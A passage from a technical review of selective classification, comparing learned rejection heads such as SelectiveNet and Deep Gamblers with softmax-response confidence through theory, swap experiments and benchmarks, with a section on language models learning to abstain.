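**true cost ≤ training cost + C(predictors) + (1 + ε) × C(rejectors) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)**

Here C is the Rademacher complexity of a family, which measures how well its functions can fit random labels. The rejector family adds its own term to the bound, which gives some mathematical support to Feng and colleagues' worry that a head's parameters create another way to fail. But the bound is only an upper limit, so a richer rejector won't necessarily generalise worse.

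Minimising the cost is computationally hard, so Cortes and colleagues train on a convex substitute, called a surrogate loss. They give two guarantees that minimising the surrogate leads to the right decisions. The first applies when every possible function is allowed, but then Chow's rule already makes a separate rejector unnecessary. The second applies to restricted families, but assumes that they contain a classifier and rejector that together classify everything correctly and reject nothing. Their example satisfies neither condition, because its predictors are linear and its coin-toss region rules out perfect classification. The example shows that a good separate rejector can exist where thresholding fails, but these guarantees don't show that training will find it.

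### Training the two together with many classes

In *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) tried to extend joint training beyond two classes and found a problem. Chow's rule decides whether to reject using only the largest class probability. With two classes, that probability determines the other one, but with ten, the remaining probability can belong to one other class or be spread over nine. A jointly trained rejector generally treats those cases differently.

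One of the losses they analyse has the form

**ℓ × exp(αr) + ε × exp(−βr)**

where r is the rejector's output, ℓ is a classification loss, and α and β are positive constants. The system answers when r is positive. Let W be the lowest expected value of ℓ that any classifier could achieve on an input. Differentiating with respect to r shows that the best r is positive exactly when W is less than ε × β/α. In effect, the rejector applies a threshold to W instead of to the largest class probability.

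This would be harmless if W depended only on the largest probability. With the exponential loss that Ni and colleagues consider, W equals the squared sum of the square roots of the class probabilities, minus 1. With ten classes and ε = 0.2, Chow's rule puts both of these inputs exactly on the border between answering and declining:

| True class probabilities | W | β/α that puts the input on the border |
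|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for one class, 0.2 for one rival | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.8 for one class, 0.022 for each of nine rivals | 4.0 | 20 |

No choice of constants satisfies both rows. With a ratio of 4, when the best class has nine equally likely rivals, the rejector declines the input until that class's probability reaches about 98.7%, although 80% should be enough. With a ratio of 20, it accepts every input with only two possible classes, even when each has a probability of 50%. For K classes, the required ratio is 2√((1 − ε)/ε) when only two classes are possible and (K − 2) + 2√((K − 1)(1 − ε)/ε) when the best class has K − 1 equally likely rivals. These are equal only when K is 2.

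More data wouldn't fix this, because the analysis already assumes unlimited data and unrestricted functions. Ni and colleagues derive a general condition for losses that are convex and smooth in r, and show that a logistic version fails too. They leave open whether any joint loss works. They instead propose training the classifier alone with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and applying Chow's rule to its softmax probabilities. In the same idealised setting, this gives the optimal decisions, and changing ε requires only a new threshold.

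SelectiveNet has a related defect, because its head also weights a cross-entropy loss. Even if the network learned the true probabilities, its head would first accept the inputs with the lowest expected cross-entropy, which is the entropy of the class probabilities. An input with class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an entropy of 0.61, while one with 0.8 on one class and the rest split equally among nine others has an entropy of 0.94. The head would accept the first input before the second, although the first prediction is wrong 30% of the time and the second only 20%. Entropy and the largest probability usually agree on which inputs are hard, so the effect may be small, but better training wouldn't remove it.

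### The replies from Mao, Mohri and Zhong

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, confirm the obstacle for joint losses of the form above. They prove that training can't be guaranteed to approach the optimal decisions unless W is a specific function of the largest class probability alone. They then answer the open question by giving three classification losses that meet this condition.

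The simplest loss is the mean absolute error, which is 1 minus the softmax probability of the true class. Its W is 1 minus the largest true probability, so W equals 0.2 for both inputs in the table above. With this loss, setting α equal to β reproduces Chow's rule.

All three losses are awkward to use. Networks are hard to train with the mean absolute error. The second loss requires the class scores to sum to zero, which doesn't fit the usual softmax setup, and the third is not convex. Mao and colleagues acknowledge these problems and describe their aim here as mainly theoretical.

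Their more practical answer is to train in two stages. They first train the classifier with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy and freeze it. They then train the rejector on a loss such as

**(1 if the classifier is wrong, otherwise 0) × exp(r) + ε × exp(−r)**

If the classifier errs on an input with probability e, the best output is r = ½ ln(ε/e). This is positive exactly when e is below ε, as Chow's rule requires. It also falls as e rises, so it ranks inputs correctly at every coverage. The first term must indicate whether the classifier was actually wrong. Mao and colleagues warn that the guarantee may fail if a surrogate classification loss replaces it.

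Their bounds also apply to restricted families of functions, but with correction terms that vanish only in special cases, such as when all functions are allowed. Two-stage training thus removes the difficulty with many classes, but it doesn't supply the misclassified examples that a rejection head needs to learn from.

Abstention logits have a different limitation, which Mao and colleagues illustrate with points in a disc. One straight line separates predictable points from those equally likely to belong to either class, and another separates the two classes on the predictable side. A linear predictor with a separate linear rejector solves this exactly, but a linear abstention logit can't. The system compares the abstention logit with the larger of the two class scores, so the boundary of the rejected region bends where the predicted class changes, when it should be straight. A more complex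 abstention logit would solve the problem, so this example doesn't rule out abstention logits in deep networks.

Mao and colleagues compared their methods with two abstention-logit losses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The figures are the average cost per image, counting 1 for each accepted error and ε for each rejection, over three runs:

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
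|---|---|---|---|
| Rejector trained after the classifier | 0.94% | 3.31% | 9.23% |
| Both trained together, mean absolute error | 2.22% | 3.64% | 14.99% |
| Abstention logit, 2020 loss | 1.61% | 4.48% | 10.40% |
| Abstention logit, 2022 loss | 2.16% | 3.62% | 14.99% |

Two-stage training has the lowest cost on all three datasets. But Mao and colleagues left softmax response out of the comparison because earlier work had found confidence-based rejection inferior to abstention-logit losses. The methods also train their classifiers differently, so a lower cost could come from better predictions as well as better rejection. These results favour training the rejector after the classifier, but they don't show that the rejector beats the same classifier's own confidence.

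### How much of the gap is ranking error

Even an ideal head couldn't match the perfect ranking, which puts every correct answer ahead of every wrong one, because that ranking requires knowing how each case turns out. If an input is equally likely to have either of two labels, nothing in the input reveals whether the classifier will be right.

Rabanser and Papernot study the difference in accuracy between a real system and the perfect ranking at the same coverage. An intermediate step in their proof splits it exactly into two parts:

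**gap = (perfect ranking − ranking by q) + (ranking by q − actual ranking)**

Each term is the accuracy on the accepted inputs. The second bracket is the ranking error, the only part that a better score can remove without changing the classifier. Reducing the first bracket requires a different classifier or more informative inputs.

Rabanser and Papernot then bound the gap by the sum of ranking error, label noise and approximation error, which is meant to capture a classifier too simple for the task. They also add terms for finite samples, imperfect training and distribution shift. The first three terms are useful as a list of causes, but the bound can fail as printed. Suppose every input has a 30% chance of belonging to class 1 and a 70% chance of belonging to class 0, and the classifier always predicts 1. At 30% coverage, the perfect ranking is 100% accurate and the classifier is 30% accurate,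 so the gap is 70 points. The formulas give 30 points of label noise and no ranking error. They also give no approximation error, because the paper defines it as zero for any classifier that always predicts 1. The exact split doesn't have this problem.

Their experiments suggest that factors other than the choice of score can contribute a great deal to the gap. They gave multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark to a language model with 4 billion parameters and ranked its answers by softmax response. The gap averaged over all coverages was 0.107 on the full set, 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. With a 12-billion-parameter version of the model, the full-set gap was 0.082. Softmax response may also rank noisy questions worse, so we can't attribute the whole difference to noise. Still, a large gap alone is poor evidence that a system needs a rejection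 head.

### When a head can help

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, study when a second model can forecast a classifier's loss better than the classifier itself can. For two-class problems and losses that reward honest probabilities, such as squared error, they prove that a second model can do better only if the classifier is miscalibrated on some identifiable group of inputs. They also prove a converse, that suitable miscalibration of this kind allows a second model to do better.

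A head attached to the classifier's own network therefore either forecasts the loss little better than the classifier does, or does better because the classifier has failed to use information available to it. In the second case, the head's advantage points to a way of improving the classifier's probabilities. Gollakota and colleagues note that such a head may still help during training by exposing these failures. They also note that a second model can have a lasting advantage if it sees something new, such as a doctor's observations that an X-ray classifier never received.

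Better forecasts don't always improve selection, because recalibration can improve a forecast without reordering the inputs. To improve selection, **the head has to predict which answers are right among inputs with the same softmax response**, or in practice, among inputs within a narrow band of softmax response.

Suppose that accuracy rises with softmax response, and that the head's output adds no information about correctness once we know the softmax response. The probability of a correct answer given both scores then depends only on softmax response, so by the exchange argument, no ranking built from the two can beat ranking by softmax response alone. If accuracy instead falls over some range of softmax response, a head can help by reversing the order there, but a fixed adjustment to softmax response would have the same effect.

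Whether a learned score meets the condition has to be measured, and results differ. In *Unsure but Certain* (2026), a model that reads a language model's internal values ranked correct answers above wrong ones with an AUC of 0.720, compared with 0.581 for the language model's confidence combined with a detector of corrupted inputs. In *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (2026), learned heads did worse than the model's own confidence, with an AURC of about 0.315 compared with 0.265.

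An invented set of 1,000 photographs illustrates the condition. The classifier is calibrated on average at every level of softmax response, but at 0.80 its accuracy depends on whether the photograph is sharp:

| Softmax response | Photographs | Inputs | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | all | 400 | 20 | 95% |
| 0.80 | sharp | 200 | 10 | 95% |
| 0.80 | blurred | 200 | 70 | 65% |
| 0.60 | all | 200 | 80 | 60% |

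At 60% coverage, softmax response accepts the 400 photographs in the top row and a random half of the 400 at 0.80. It makes 20 + 40 = 60 errors, a selective risk of 10%. A head that also detects blur accepts the 200 sharp photographs from that second group instead of a random half, cutting the errors to 30 and the risk to 5%. If the accuracies in the table are all that anyone can predict from the photographs, no score can remove the remaining 5 points. The perfect ranking would make no errors at this coverage, because the classifier gets 820 photographs right and only 600 are accepted.

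The benefit also depends on coverage. At 80%, both rules accept the first three rows, so detecting blur gains nothing.

Now suppose the head detects only blur and uses none of the classifier's other information. Suppose also that half the photographs in the top and bottom rows are sharp, and that sharpness doesn't affect accuracy in those rows. The head accepts all 500 sharp photographs, with 60 errors, and a random 100 of the blurred ones, with about 24 more. Replacing softmax response with this head would therefore raise the selective risk from 10% to 14%, even though using the two together would halve it.

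## Experiments that keep the classifier and replace the head

The main evidence for SelectiveNet is an experiment with CIFAR-10. Geifman and El-Yaniv reported that, at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet misclassified 0.86% of the images it accepted, while a network using softmax response misclassified 1.05%. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so each network accepted about 8,000, of which SelectiveNet misclassified about 69 and the softmax-response network about 84. SelectiveNet also had the lower error at the five other coverages they tried. On photographs of cats and dogs at 80% coverage, it made about half as many errors (0.35% against 0.68%).

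These rates come from different classifiers. For softmax response, Geifman and El-Yaniv trained an ordinary network, with the same main body as SelectiveNet, to classify every image. SelectiveNet's classifier was trained jointly with its selection head. SelectiveNet may therefore have made fewer errors because its head ranked images better, because its classifier was better, or both. The results at full coverage don't show which, because the paper reports 6.79% with the same spread for both systems, which suggests that both figures came from one ordinary network.

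Specialising for one level of coverage doesn't explain the result at 80%. When Geifman and El-Yaniv took networks trained for 90% coverage and moved the threshold to accept 80%, the error was 0.79%, slightly below the 0.86% of networks trained for 80%. Specialisation mattered more at 70%, where networks trained for that level had an error of 0.32%, compared with 0.51% for those trained for 90%.

### The swap test

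Feng and colleagues trained networks with SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training in the usual way, then ranked each network's predictions twice, once by the method's own score and once by softmax response. The predicted classes are the same both times, so any difference in selective risk comes from the ranking rather than the classifier. For the same reason, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compares confidence scores on the same classifier wherever possible.

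To replace an abstention logit with the softmax response, Feng and colleagues first delete the logit, then compute the softmax over the class logits alone. If a network gives 0.60 to cat, 0.10 to fox and 0.30 to abstaining, the softmax response becomes 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86. If the logit stayed in the softmax, a high abstention probability would lower all the class probabilities, and the replacement score would still depend on the logit.

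Their main experiment used ImageNet-100 and ResNet34, a standard image network, with three training runs per method. The test set has 5,000 images, so a system with 80% coverage answers 4,000 of them:

| Training method | Error with own score | Error with softmax response | Errors among 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | 6.00% | 4.47% | 240 against 179 |
| Deep Gamblers | 5.21% | 4.52% | 208 against 181 |
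| Self-Adaptive Training | 5.20% | 4.46% | 208 against 178 |
| Ordinary classifier | no separate score | 4.99% | 200 |

Replacing SelectiveNet's head with softmax response removes about 61 errors without retraining. That difference is too large to attribute to the choice of test images. A different sample would typically change it by only about 20 errors, even if the two methods had no accepted errors in common.

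Feng and colleagues don't report how many images the two scores disagreed on. If each score accepted 300 images that the other rejected, the error rate would have to be about 20 percentage points higher on the images that only the head accepted than on those that only softmax accepted. With fewer disagreements, the difference would have to be larger.

For all three methods, softmax response did at least as well as the method's own score at every coverage from 10% to 90%. For SelectiveNet, the advantage was about 1.5 points at 90% and 80% coverage but only 0.2 at 50%, where errors fell from roughly 26 to 21. Below 30% coverage, SelectiveNet's classifier had collapsed.

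### A better classifier with a worse score

We can split SelectiveNet's result into two parts by comparing it with the ordinary classifier in the last row of the table. With softmax response as the score for both, replacing the ordinary network with SelectiveNet's lowers the error from 4.99% to 4.47%, which is about 21 fewer errors. Replacing softmax response with the selection head then raises the error to 6.00%, which is about 61 more errors. SelectiveNet used as designed therefore makes about 40 more errors than an ordinary network with no selection head.

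The other two methods also did slightly worse than the ordinary network when they used their own scores, though a difference of 8 errors in 4,000 means little. Feng and colleagues conclude that the good results in earlier papers came from training classifiers that generalise better, not from the new selection mechanisms.

A lower error with softmax response can mean that the classifier makes fewer mistakes or that its confidence ranks them better. Self-Adaptive Training allows a rough check because it uses the same network at every coverage. At full coverage, the ordinary network makes 716 errors and the Self-Adaptive Training network makes 679. Rejecting the 1,000 least confident images removes 516 (72%) of the ordinary network's errors and 501 (74%) of the Self-Adaptive Training network's. The Self-Adaptive Training network is more accurate, and its confidence may also rank mistakes slightly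 better. Rabanser and Papernot warn that such training methods change accuracy and ranking together, so their contributions are hard to separate precisely. Rejecting 1,000 images by the same network's abstention logit instead removes only 471 of its 679 errors.

Another experiment suggests that improvements to the classifier don't automatically carry over to the separate score. Feng and colleagues added a small term rewarding confident predictions to the Self-Adaptive Training loss. The error at 80% coverage fell from 4.46% to 3.90% with softmax response, but only from 5.20% to 5.03% with the abstention logit.

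The results also help to choose between explanations for SelectiveNet's poor ranking. One is that its loss trains the head to rank inputs by entropy. When Feng and colleagues ranked inputs by entropy, the error at 80% coverage was 5.34% on the ordinary network, against 4.99% for softmax response, and 4.76% on the Deep Gamblers network, against 4.52%. These increases of 0.2 to 0.4 points are much smaller than the 1.5-point increase with SelectiveNet's head, so most of that larger increase probably comes from a head that fits its training data and generalises poorly.

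### Other datasets and architectures

Food101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes, has a much larger test set. At 80% coverage, replacing the Self-Adaptive Training score with softmax response lowered the error from 7.99% to 6.57%, or from about 1,614 errors to about 1,327 among the 20,200 accepted images.

On Stanford Cars, which has 196 classes of car, the swap lowered the error at 80% coverage only from 26.86% to 26.39%. Results varied by more than a point between the five training runs. Much of that variation cancels, because each run applies both scores to the same network, but Feng and colleagues don't print the differences for individual runs. The advantage is clearer at 50% coverage, where it also appeared with two other architectures:

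| Architecture, Stanford Cars at 50% coverage | Own score | Softmax response |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 11.59% | 10.25% |
| RegNetX | 8.60% | 6.43% |
| ShuffleNet | 9.23% | 7.68% |

Feng and colleagues also drew seven subsets of ImageNet, with 25 to 175 classes each. At 70% coverage, softmax response had lower error in all 14 comparisons with Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training. Its advantage didn't grow steadily with the number of classes. Its advantage over Deep Gamblers, for example, was 0.30 points with 25 classes, 0.55 with 50 and 0.15 with 175. On the full ImageNet, they changed the training loss and the score at the same time, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of changing the score.

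### Pictures of the failures

Feng and colleagues plotted histograms of a SelectiveNet's wrong predictions at 80% coverage, with one panel for those the head rejected and another for those it accepted. The accepted panel includes several errors with low softmax response, which softmax response would probably have rejected. Because the histograms leave out correct predictions, they don't show how often the head rejected a confident, correct answer, or how often it was right to accept an unconfident one.

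The example photographs described earlier show both kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues picked them because the head had failed on them, so the photographs don't show how common these failures are.

*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (Mishra, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows similar photographs and also gives counts. With SelectiveNet on ImageNet-100 at 70% coverage, the system wrongly accepted 5.4% of all images and rejected another 15.6% that the classifier had right. Most of those rejections were unavoidable at that coverage. The classifier was right on 80.1% of images, but the system could answer only 70%, so even a perfect ranking would have rejected 10.1% that were classified correctly. The remaining 5.5% nearly equals the share of wrong acceptances, because each wrong answer the system accepts takes the place of a right one. These are the head's mistakes, but softmax response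 may have made some of the same ones.

### Where the abstention logit does better

Feng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results contradict the claim in their abstract that their selection strategy wins "consistently, across all coverages and all datasets". At 70% coverage, Deep Gamblers had an error of 0.30% with its abstention logit and 0.43% with softmax response, or about 21 errors against 30 among 7,000 images. The logit also did better at four of the other five coverages below 100%.

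Feng and colleagues call the differences marginal and draw no conclusion from them. The paper reports five training runs, but the printed spread is 0.00 for every Deep Gamblers figure on CIFAR-10. Five separately trained networks are unlikely to agree so closely, so the figures may come from a single run.

The exception, however, held up when Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2024) repeated the swap with five runs per method in *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification*. On CIFAR-10, the Deep Gamblers logit had the lower average error at all seven coverages from 80% to 99%. At 80% coverage, its error was 0.72%, against 0.86%. The differences are small but in the same direction as Feng and colleagues' result.

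In Wu and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary classifier using softmax response did better still, with an error of 0.68%. Perhaps Deep Gamblers' training moves some information about difficulty from the class probabilities into the abstention logit, so deleting the logit loses that information. Using the logit would then only recover what training had taken from softmax response. Feng and colleagues' figures fit this explanation less well, because their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an error of 0.55% at 70% coverage, worse than Deep Gamblers with either score.

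Wu and colleagues also found that the better score can depend on coverage. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, they trained networks to predict whether annotators had labelled a face attractive. For Deep Gamblers at 80% coverage, softmax response had an error of 13.43% and the abstention logit 14.36%. At 40% coverage, the logit had the lower error, 3.86% against 4.35%. On CIFAR-100, softmax response was better at every coverage below 100%, for both Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training.

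They suggest that an extra logit is harder to learn when there are more classes. The results on CelebA (two classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes) fit this, but Feng and colleagues' ImageNet subsets show no such trend. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) extends the comparison to 44 datasets.

### A head trained to follow softmax response

Mishra and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-100 experiment in 2026 and added a new method, SYNC. It trains a SelectiveNet with an extra penalty on the squared difference between the head's output and softmax response. The table gives the error for each network with both scores:

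| Method | Own score, 80% coverage | Softmax response, 80% coverage | Own score, 50% coverage | Softmax response, 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | 11.42% | 11.25% | 5.51% | 4.51% |
| Deep Gamblers | 19.08% | 11.81% | 18.85% | 6.17% |
| SYNC | 10.61% | 11.41% | 3.25% | 5.60% |

SelectiveNet's head almost ties with softmax response at 80% coverage, a much better result than in Feng and colleagues' experiment. The Deep Gamblers logit does far worse. Its error stays near 19% from 90% coverage down to 20%, hardly below the 20.8% at full coverage, so rejecting images by this score is little better than rejecting them at random. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The networks here are also weaker than Feng and colleagues', with full-coverage errors of about 21% compared with under 14%. The direction of the swap result is fairly stable, but its size evidently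 depends a great deal on training.

At 50% coverage, SYNC's head makes about 81 errors among 2,500 accepted images (3.25%), compared with 140 (5.60%) for softmax response on the same network. Some of this advantage arises because softmax response does worse on SYNC's network than on the plain SelectiveNet network, where its error is 4.51%. The penalty acts on the classifier as well as the head, so it may have made the class probabilities worse. But SYNC's head also has a lower error than softmax response on the plain network.

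SYNC's head beat softmax response on ImageNet-100, so a jointly trained head need not rank worse than the classifier's own confidence. A head that copied softmax response exactly could never beat it, so SYNC's head must have learned something more from the rest of the loss. On CIFAR-100 at 80% coverage, however, with the same form of penalty, the head did slightly worse, with an error of 11.98% compared with 11.74% for softmax response on the same network.

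### Training the score on separate data

SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training learn when to reject from the classifier's own training examples, so experiments that replace their heads don't show how well a head would work if it learned from the classifier's errors on new data. These experiments also don't test ConfidNet's approach of freezing the classifier before training the head, or combining the head with softmax response.

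In *Selective Surgical Action-Center Localization*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a swap with separate data and got the opposite result. Their network looks at a frame of surgical video and predicts the point at the centre of the action. They had 5,000 frames from 50 operations. In each round, they used 25 operations to train the network, 5 to choose its best version, 10 to train a separate score and 10 to test the system. The score is a logistic regression, a simple linear model that takes 523 numbers from the frozen network and predicts whether the network's point is right.

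At 80% coverage, ranking predictions by the entropy of the network's own output rejected 6.15 correct predictions per 100 frames, while ranking them by the learned score rejected 2.99. The network gets about 49 frames in 100 right, so selective risk was roughly 46% with entropy and 42% with the learned score.

This score had far more mistakes to learn from than a head trained on examples that an image classifier has already fitted. The network is wrong on about half of all frames, so 1,000 frames from new operations contain about 500 errors. The entropy baseline also had a weakness on the 1,453 of the 5,000 frames that have no valid point to report. It measures how widely the network spreads its prediction over the image, and the network can produce a concentrated prediction even for these frames. The learned score could use a separate output trained to recognise them.

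We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the separate data. A cleaner test would be to freeze Feng and colleagues' ImageNet-100 networks, train new heads on held-out images, and compare those heads with softmax response.

### Abstention learned by a language model

A language model can also learn to abstain by answering "I don't know", with no separate head. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model to do this improves its answers or its choice of which questions to decline. They studied TruthRL, which rewards a model with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. They compared the trained model with the original model, which answered every question and then withheld its least confident answers until its coverage matched the trained model's.

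The training changes the answers, so a plain swap isn't possible. Zhang and colleagues instead split the risk exactly. If the starting model has an error rate r₀ and the system answers a share c of the questions, then

**risk = r₀/c − A − [(1 − c)/c] × D**

A measures improvement in answering and is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. D measures improvement in abstaining and is the share of declined questions that the starting model would have got wrong.

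Across three models and three sets of factual questions, TruthRL's average D was 84.3%. Ranking the starting model's answers by semantic entropy gave an average D of 84.6%. Semantic entropy is calculated by sampling several answers and measuring how much their meanings differ. TruthRL's average A was 5.1 points, while the starting model's is zero by definition. TruthRL therefore had lower risk than semantic entropy because it answered better. SelectiveNet's training similarly improved its classifier.

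The parallel doesn't extend to the model's simplest confidence score, the average log-probability of the words in an answer. This score is the closest counterpart to softmax response here, but its D was only 59.5%. By that comparison, TruthRL was much better at selecting what to decline.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer correctly and left abstention to a separate score. The best version used a correctness probe, a small model trained on the language model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. Its average risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Training for accuracy often made the language model's own confidence less informative, but a probe refitted after that training separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before.

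## Comparisons across many datasets and under distribution shift

The swap experiments used only a few image datasets, and neither softmax response nor the separate scores were consistently better. Larger benchmarks can show which is better more often, but most of them compare complete systems, so they don't fully separate the score's effect from the classifier's.

### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

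In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, the widest comparison of its time, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues tested 18 methods in 2024. Twenty of their datasets contain images, and 24 contain tables such as census or bank records. They set thresholds on separate calibration data for seven coverages between 70% and 99%. To put easy and hard datasets on one scale, they divided each system's error on its accepted inputs by the error of a trivial classifier that always names the most common class. These are the average relative errors on datasets with more than two classes:

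| Method | 99% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response, averaged over ten networks | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Softmax response, one network | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| SELE | 0.252 | 0.217 |
| REG | 0.256 | 0.256 |

REG and SELE, the loss-predicting and ranking scores from Franc and colleagues, came last here. Pugnana and colleagues trained the classifier on half the training data and the score on the other half. At 99% coverage a system accepts almost everything, so the higher errors there mainly reflect classifiers trained on less data. But REG's relative error was no lower at 70% coverage, so its score did little to help choose what to reject.

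This doesn't show that held-out errors are useless for training a head. The benchmark's settings were chosen by cross-entropy, coverage and validation accuracy, and these criteria don't necessarily favour a score that ranks errors well. For several image datasets, the search picked a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁸ for REG's score network, which is so low that training may hardly have changed the network. Some of the rates chosen for ConfidNet were equally low.

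On two-class datasets, relative error with one network's softmax response fell from 0.488 at 99% coverage to 0.363 at 70%. With the Deep Gamblers logit, it fell only from 0.615 to 0.564.

In Pugnana and colleagues' comparison, softmax response averaged over ten networks ranked first at every coverage, but between 8 and 14 methods were statistically tied at the top, depending on the coverage and the type of dataset. Six of the eight methods with a learned acceptance score fell significantly behind the leaders at least once, compared with only one of the seven that rank inputs by softmax response. Self-Adaptive Training's abstention logit never fell significantly behind, with or without an added term that rewards confident predictions.

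The list includes SelectiveNet with its own head but not with softmax response. Both versions fell behind when the training loss included the term for confident predictions. With this term, the softmax-response version had a higher relative error at 70% coverage than at 99% (0.218 against 0.195) on tabular datasets with more than two classes. This can happen because each coverage has its own network, and replacing the head doesn't improve a poor classifier.

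### What a statistical tie can hide

These ties come from a test that compares average ranks. Sixteen methods apply to the 20 datasets with more than two classes. If each dataset counts once, two methods' average ranks must differ by about 5.2 places for the difference to be significant under the standard test. Finishing last instead of first on one dataset changes a method's average rank by only 15/20, or 0.75 places, so a method can fail badly on one dataset and still tie for the lead.

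Two of the tables show how much the outcome can vary. Adult contains census records, and the task is to predict whether a person's income is high. ALOI describes images of 1,000 objects by 128 numbers each. The percentages are error rates for SelectiveNet, trained with the same loss and settings in both columns:

| Target coverage | Adult, own head | Adult, softmax response | ALOI, own head | ALOI, softmax response |
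|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10.8% | 11.4% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 9.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| 85% | 8.0% | 7.8% | 2.3% | 0.8% |

On Adult, the two scores give nearly equal errors, and the printed errors are identical at 80% and 70% coverage. At a 99% coverage target, the head's error is 12.3% and softmax response's is 13.2%, but these aren't directly comparable because the head accepted only 92.4% of the inputs, while softmax response accepted 99.1%. On ALOI at 85% coverage, a system would accept about 18,360 of the 21,600 test inputs and make about 420 mistakes with the head or about 150 with softmax response.

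ConfidNet did worse still on ALOI. At 85% coverage its error was 3.0%, compared with 0.2% for an ordinary classifier with softmax response. At 99% coverage the two systems had almost the same error, 3.5% and 3.6%, so the classifiers were probably about equally good and the difference at 85% came from how the systems ranked their predictions. ALOI has 1,000 classes, so the result fits Wu and colleagues' suggestion that abstention is harder to learn when there are many classes, though one dataset is weak support.

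### Rejecting the rarer class

An error rate also doesn't show whether the system rejects one class more than another. On seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class makes up at most a quarter of the inputs, Pugnana and colleagues divided that class's share of accepted inputs by its share of all inputs. A ratio of 1 means that rejection leaves the class mix unchanged. SelectiveNet's average ratio was 0.946 at 99% coverage and 0.375 at 70%, the lowest of all the methods, followed by Deep Gamblers at 0.413.

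Suppose 200 of 1,000 inputs belong to the rarer class. At 70% coverage and a value of 0.375, the system answers about 52 of those 200 and 648 of the other 800, so it declines 74% of the rarer class and 19% of the common one.

The learned head is only partly responsible. Eleven of the 18 methods had values below 0.5 at 70% coverage, and at least three of those eleven don't use a learned acceptance score, since only eight methods do. On Adult at the same target, SelectiveNet's value was 0.550 with its own head and 0.577 with softmax response. Where classes overlap, members of the rarer class tend to get less certain predictions, so any rule that only minimises errors will decline more of them.

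Two methods designed for unbalanced classes, PlugInAUC and AUCross, kept the average value close to 1, but this can greatly reduce accuracy. On Adult at a target of 70%, PlugInAUC had a value of 1.222 but an error of 12.8%, compared with SelectiveNet's 4.5%. AUCross had a value of 0.872 and an error of 5.7%.

### Inputs that belong to no class

Pugnana and colleagues also gave the image classifiers pictures made of random pixels. These belong to no class, so an ideal system would decline them all. None of the 16 methods tested did so on every dataset. An ensemble of ten networks, scored by the entropy of their combined output, had the best average result. It accepted 46% of the random pictures with thresholds set for 99% coverage and 15% with thresholds set for 70%. Ranking by the networks' average softmax response instead gave acceptance rates of 70% and 22%.

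On one collection of microscope images, most methods accepted nearly all the random pictures, while REG and the entropy-based ensemble rejected every one. But REG was clearly the worst method in a milder test, in which the networks received real pictures from another collection, such as CIFAR-100 photographs for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

In the milder test, SelectiveNet's head rejected every CIFAR-10 photograph given to networks trained on house numbers, at thresholds for 75% and 70% coverage. Eleven of the 16 methods accepted fewer than 1% of the photographs at the 70% threshold, so this result does little to distinguish SelectiveNet.

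Pugnana and colleagues attribute the failures to where inputs lie relative to the learned boundary between classes. All these methods, including learned heads and softmax response, tend to reject inputs near the boundary. But an unfamiliar input can lie far from it, where the system is confident in one class without good reason, so the methods may fail to reject it.

### Known classes under changed conditions

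A more common problem is a familiar object photographed under new conditions. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested softmax response and three learned scores on several such changes. They used convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, and computed the softmax at high numerical precision to avoid rounding errors. The figures are AURC times 1,000, so 62.3 means an average selective risk of 6.23% over all coverages:

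| Test data | Softmax response | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 62.3 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 |
| iWildCam, shifted | 69.5 | 144 | 88.8 | 100 |
| BREEDS (broad object classes) | 8.19 | 8.30 | 11.0 | 9.71 |
| BREEDS, unseen subclasses | 175 | 176 | 185 | 179 |
| CAMELYON (tissue samples) | 10.1 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 33.8 |
| CAMELYON, shifted | 143 | 132 | 218 | 282 |
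| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen subclasses | 230 | 232 | 376 | 241 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.22 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 93.0 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 97.5 |

The rows without a named change use test data from the training distribution. On iWildCam, all three learned scores did much worse than softmax response even without a shift, so distribution shift can't explain their failure. Jaeger and colleagues give an accuracy of about 76% for an iWildCam classifier of this kind. At that accuracy, random ranking would score about 240 and perfect ranking about 31. If ConfidNet's classifier was similarly accurate, ConfidNet's score of 143 is about halfway between random and perfect ranking.

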